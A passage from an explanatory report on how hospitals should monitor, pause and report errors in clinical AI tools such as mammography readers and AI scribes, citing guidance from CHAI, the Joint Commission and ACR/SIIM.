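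The past cases from step 2 make this practical if the hospital keeps them. It can run both versions on the same 60 cancers and compare the results case by case. Suppose each version finds 54, a sensitivity of 90%. The new version may still miss four cancers that the old one found and find four that the old one missed. If all four new misses are in women with dense breasts, there is a problem that the overall sensitivity doesn't show. The hospital should add recent cases each year, because otherwise the set will eventually consist of images from scanners it no longer owns.

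None of this works if the hospital learns about an update only after it is installed. The contract should require advance notice, allow time for testing and let the hospital return to the previous version. This matters most for scribes and other tools built on a language model, because the vendor may rent the model from another company that changes it.

### When to stop, and what takes over

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate limits for issuing a warning and for stopping use. Both must be wide enough to allow for chance variation. If an AI normally flags 100 of 1,000 scans a week, the count will fall outside 81 to 119 in about one week in 20 even when nothing is wrong. It will fall outside 72 to 128 less than once in five years. A department could investigate when the count crosses the inner limits and pause the software when it crosses the outer ones.

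The right limits also depend on the consequences of a pause. If software closes normal cases without a clinician, the department can send those cases back to radiologists at the inner limit, since a false alarm only adds some reading time. But unnecessarily pausing an alert that may be preventing deaths could harm patients.

Some errors justify stopping an AI after a single case, without waiting for the error rate to cross a limit. Examples include an AI scribe putting one patient's allergies into another patient's note and an imaging system attaching a result to the wrong scan. The American College of Radiology asks practices to decide in advance who can take an AI offline. It also suggests rules for stopping use in children, for example if the system repeatedly sends their scans to the wrong software or if clinicians keep overriding its results.

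Clinicians have to be ready to take over when the AI fails or is switched off. At Mayo, when an algorithm that outlines the arteries of the head and neck failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. A breast screening programme would have more work to absorb. If it reads 100,000 examinations a year and AI has cut readings by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, switching the AI off would add about 1,700 readings a week. A programme that has already let those readers go would lack the staff to stop using the AI, so it should either keep an agreement with another service or accept in writing that women will wait longer.

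After it stops using the assistant, the hospital has to find the patients whom the fault may have affected. It can do this only if it logged each output with the software version and time. It should then retest the repaired software before switching it back on.

Staff should report AI errors through the hospital's usual system for patient safety incidents. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance suggests also sending the reports, without patients' names, to a patient safety organisation, which collects reports from many hospitals. If the product is a medical device, the hospital should also use the FDA's reporting routes. Nash and colleagues point out that staff report few problems with medical devices, so reports cannot replace monitoring. For example, if AI misses a cancer in a mammogram that no clinician reads, staff will not report the error for months, if ever.

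### Guidance for hospitals, and how many test locally

The FDA is still consulting on monitoring for generative AI devices, so US hospitals depend largely on guidance from professional bodies. On 27 May, CHAI (2026) released eight playbooks that add detailed steps to its joint guidance with the Joint Commission, including steps for risk assessment, training and outside suppliers. The Joint Commission launched a certification the following week, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certification is voluntary and applies to hospitals, not AI products, so it does not show that a given tool works in a certified hospital.

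The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine issued the latest guidance for imaging, a practice parameter, in May 2026. It covers software for detection, triage, diagnosis and measurement, as well as generative tools that the FDA does not regulate, but not AI used to acquire or reconstruct images. The two organisations call for a governance group, an inventory of all AI in use, local testing, continuous monitoring and a log of when clinicians accept or override results. They also recommend that only physicians who could do the work without the AI should use it, which leaves little room for autonomous reporting. They describe the document as educational and warn against treating it as a legal standard of care. A formal accreditation programme may follow, and AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the college expects a vote in spring 2027.

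In 2023, many hospitals fell short of what this guidance now asks. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes a study of 2,425 US hospitals, based on a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, such as tools that identify high-risk patients, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that were wealthier, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models were more likely to test. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not show how many patients with the disease each test included.

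*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that a small hospital may have to trust the vendor. Pooling cases with other hospitals is a better option. If a hospital has only 10 cases of a disease and the software misses none, it can rule out only miss rates above about 26%. Six such hospitals with the same product and similar equipment could pool their 60 cases and rule out miss rates above 5%. Each hospital would still have to check that its own data reach the software, which takes no statistics and little money.
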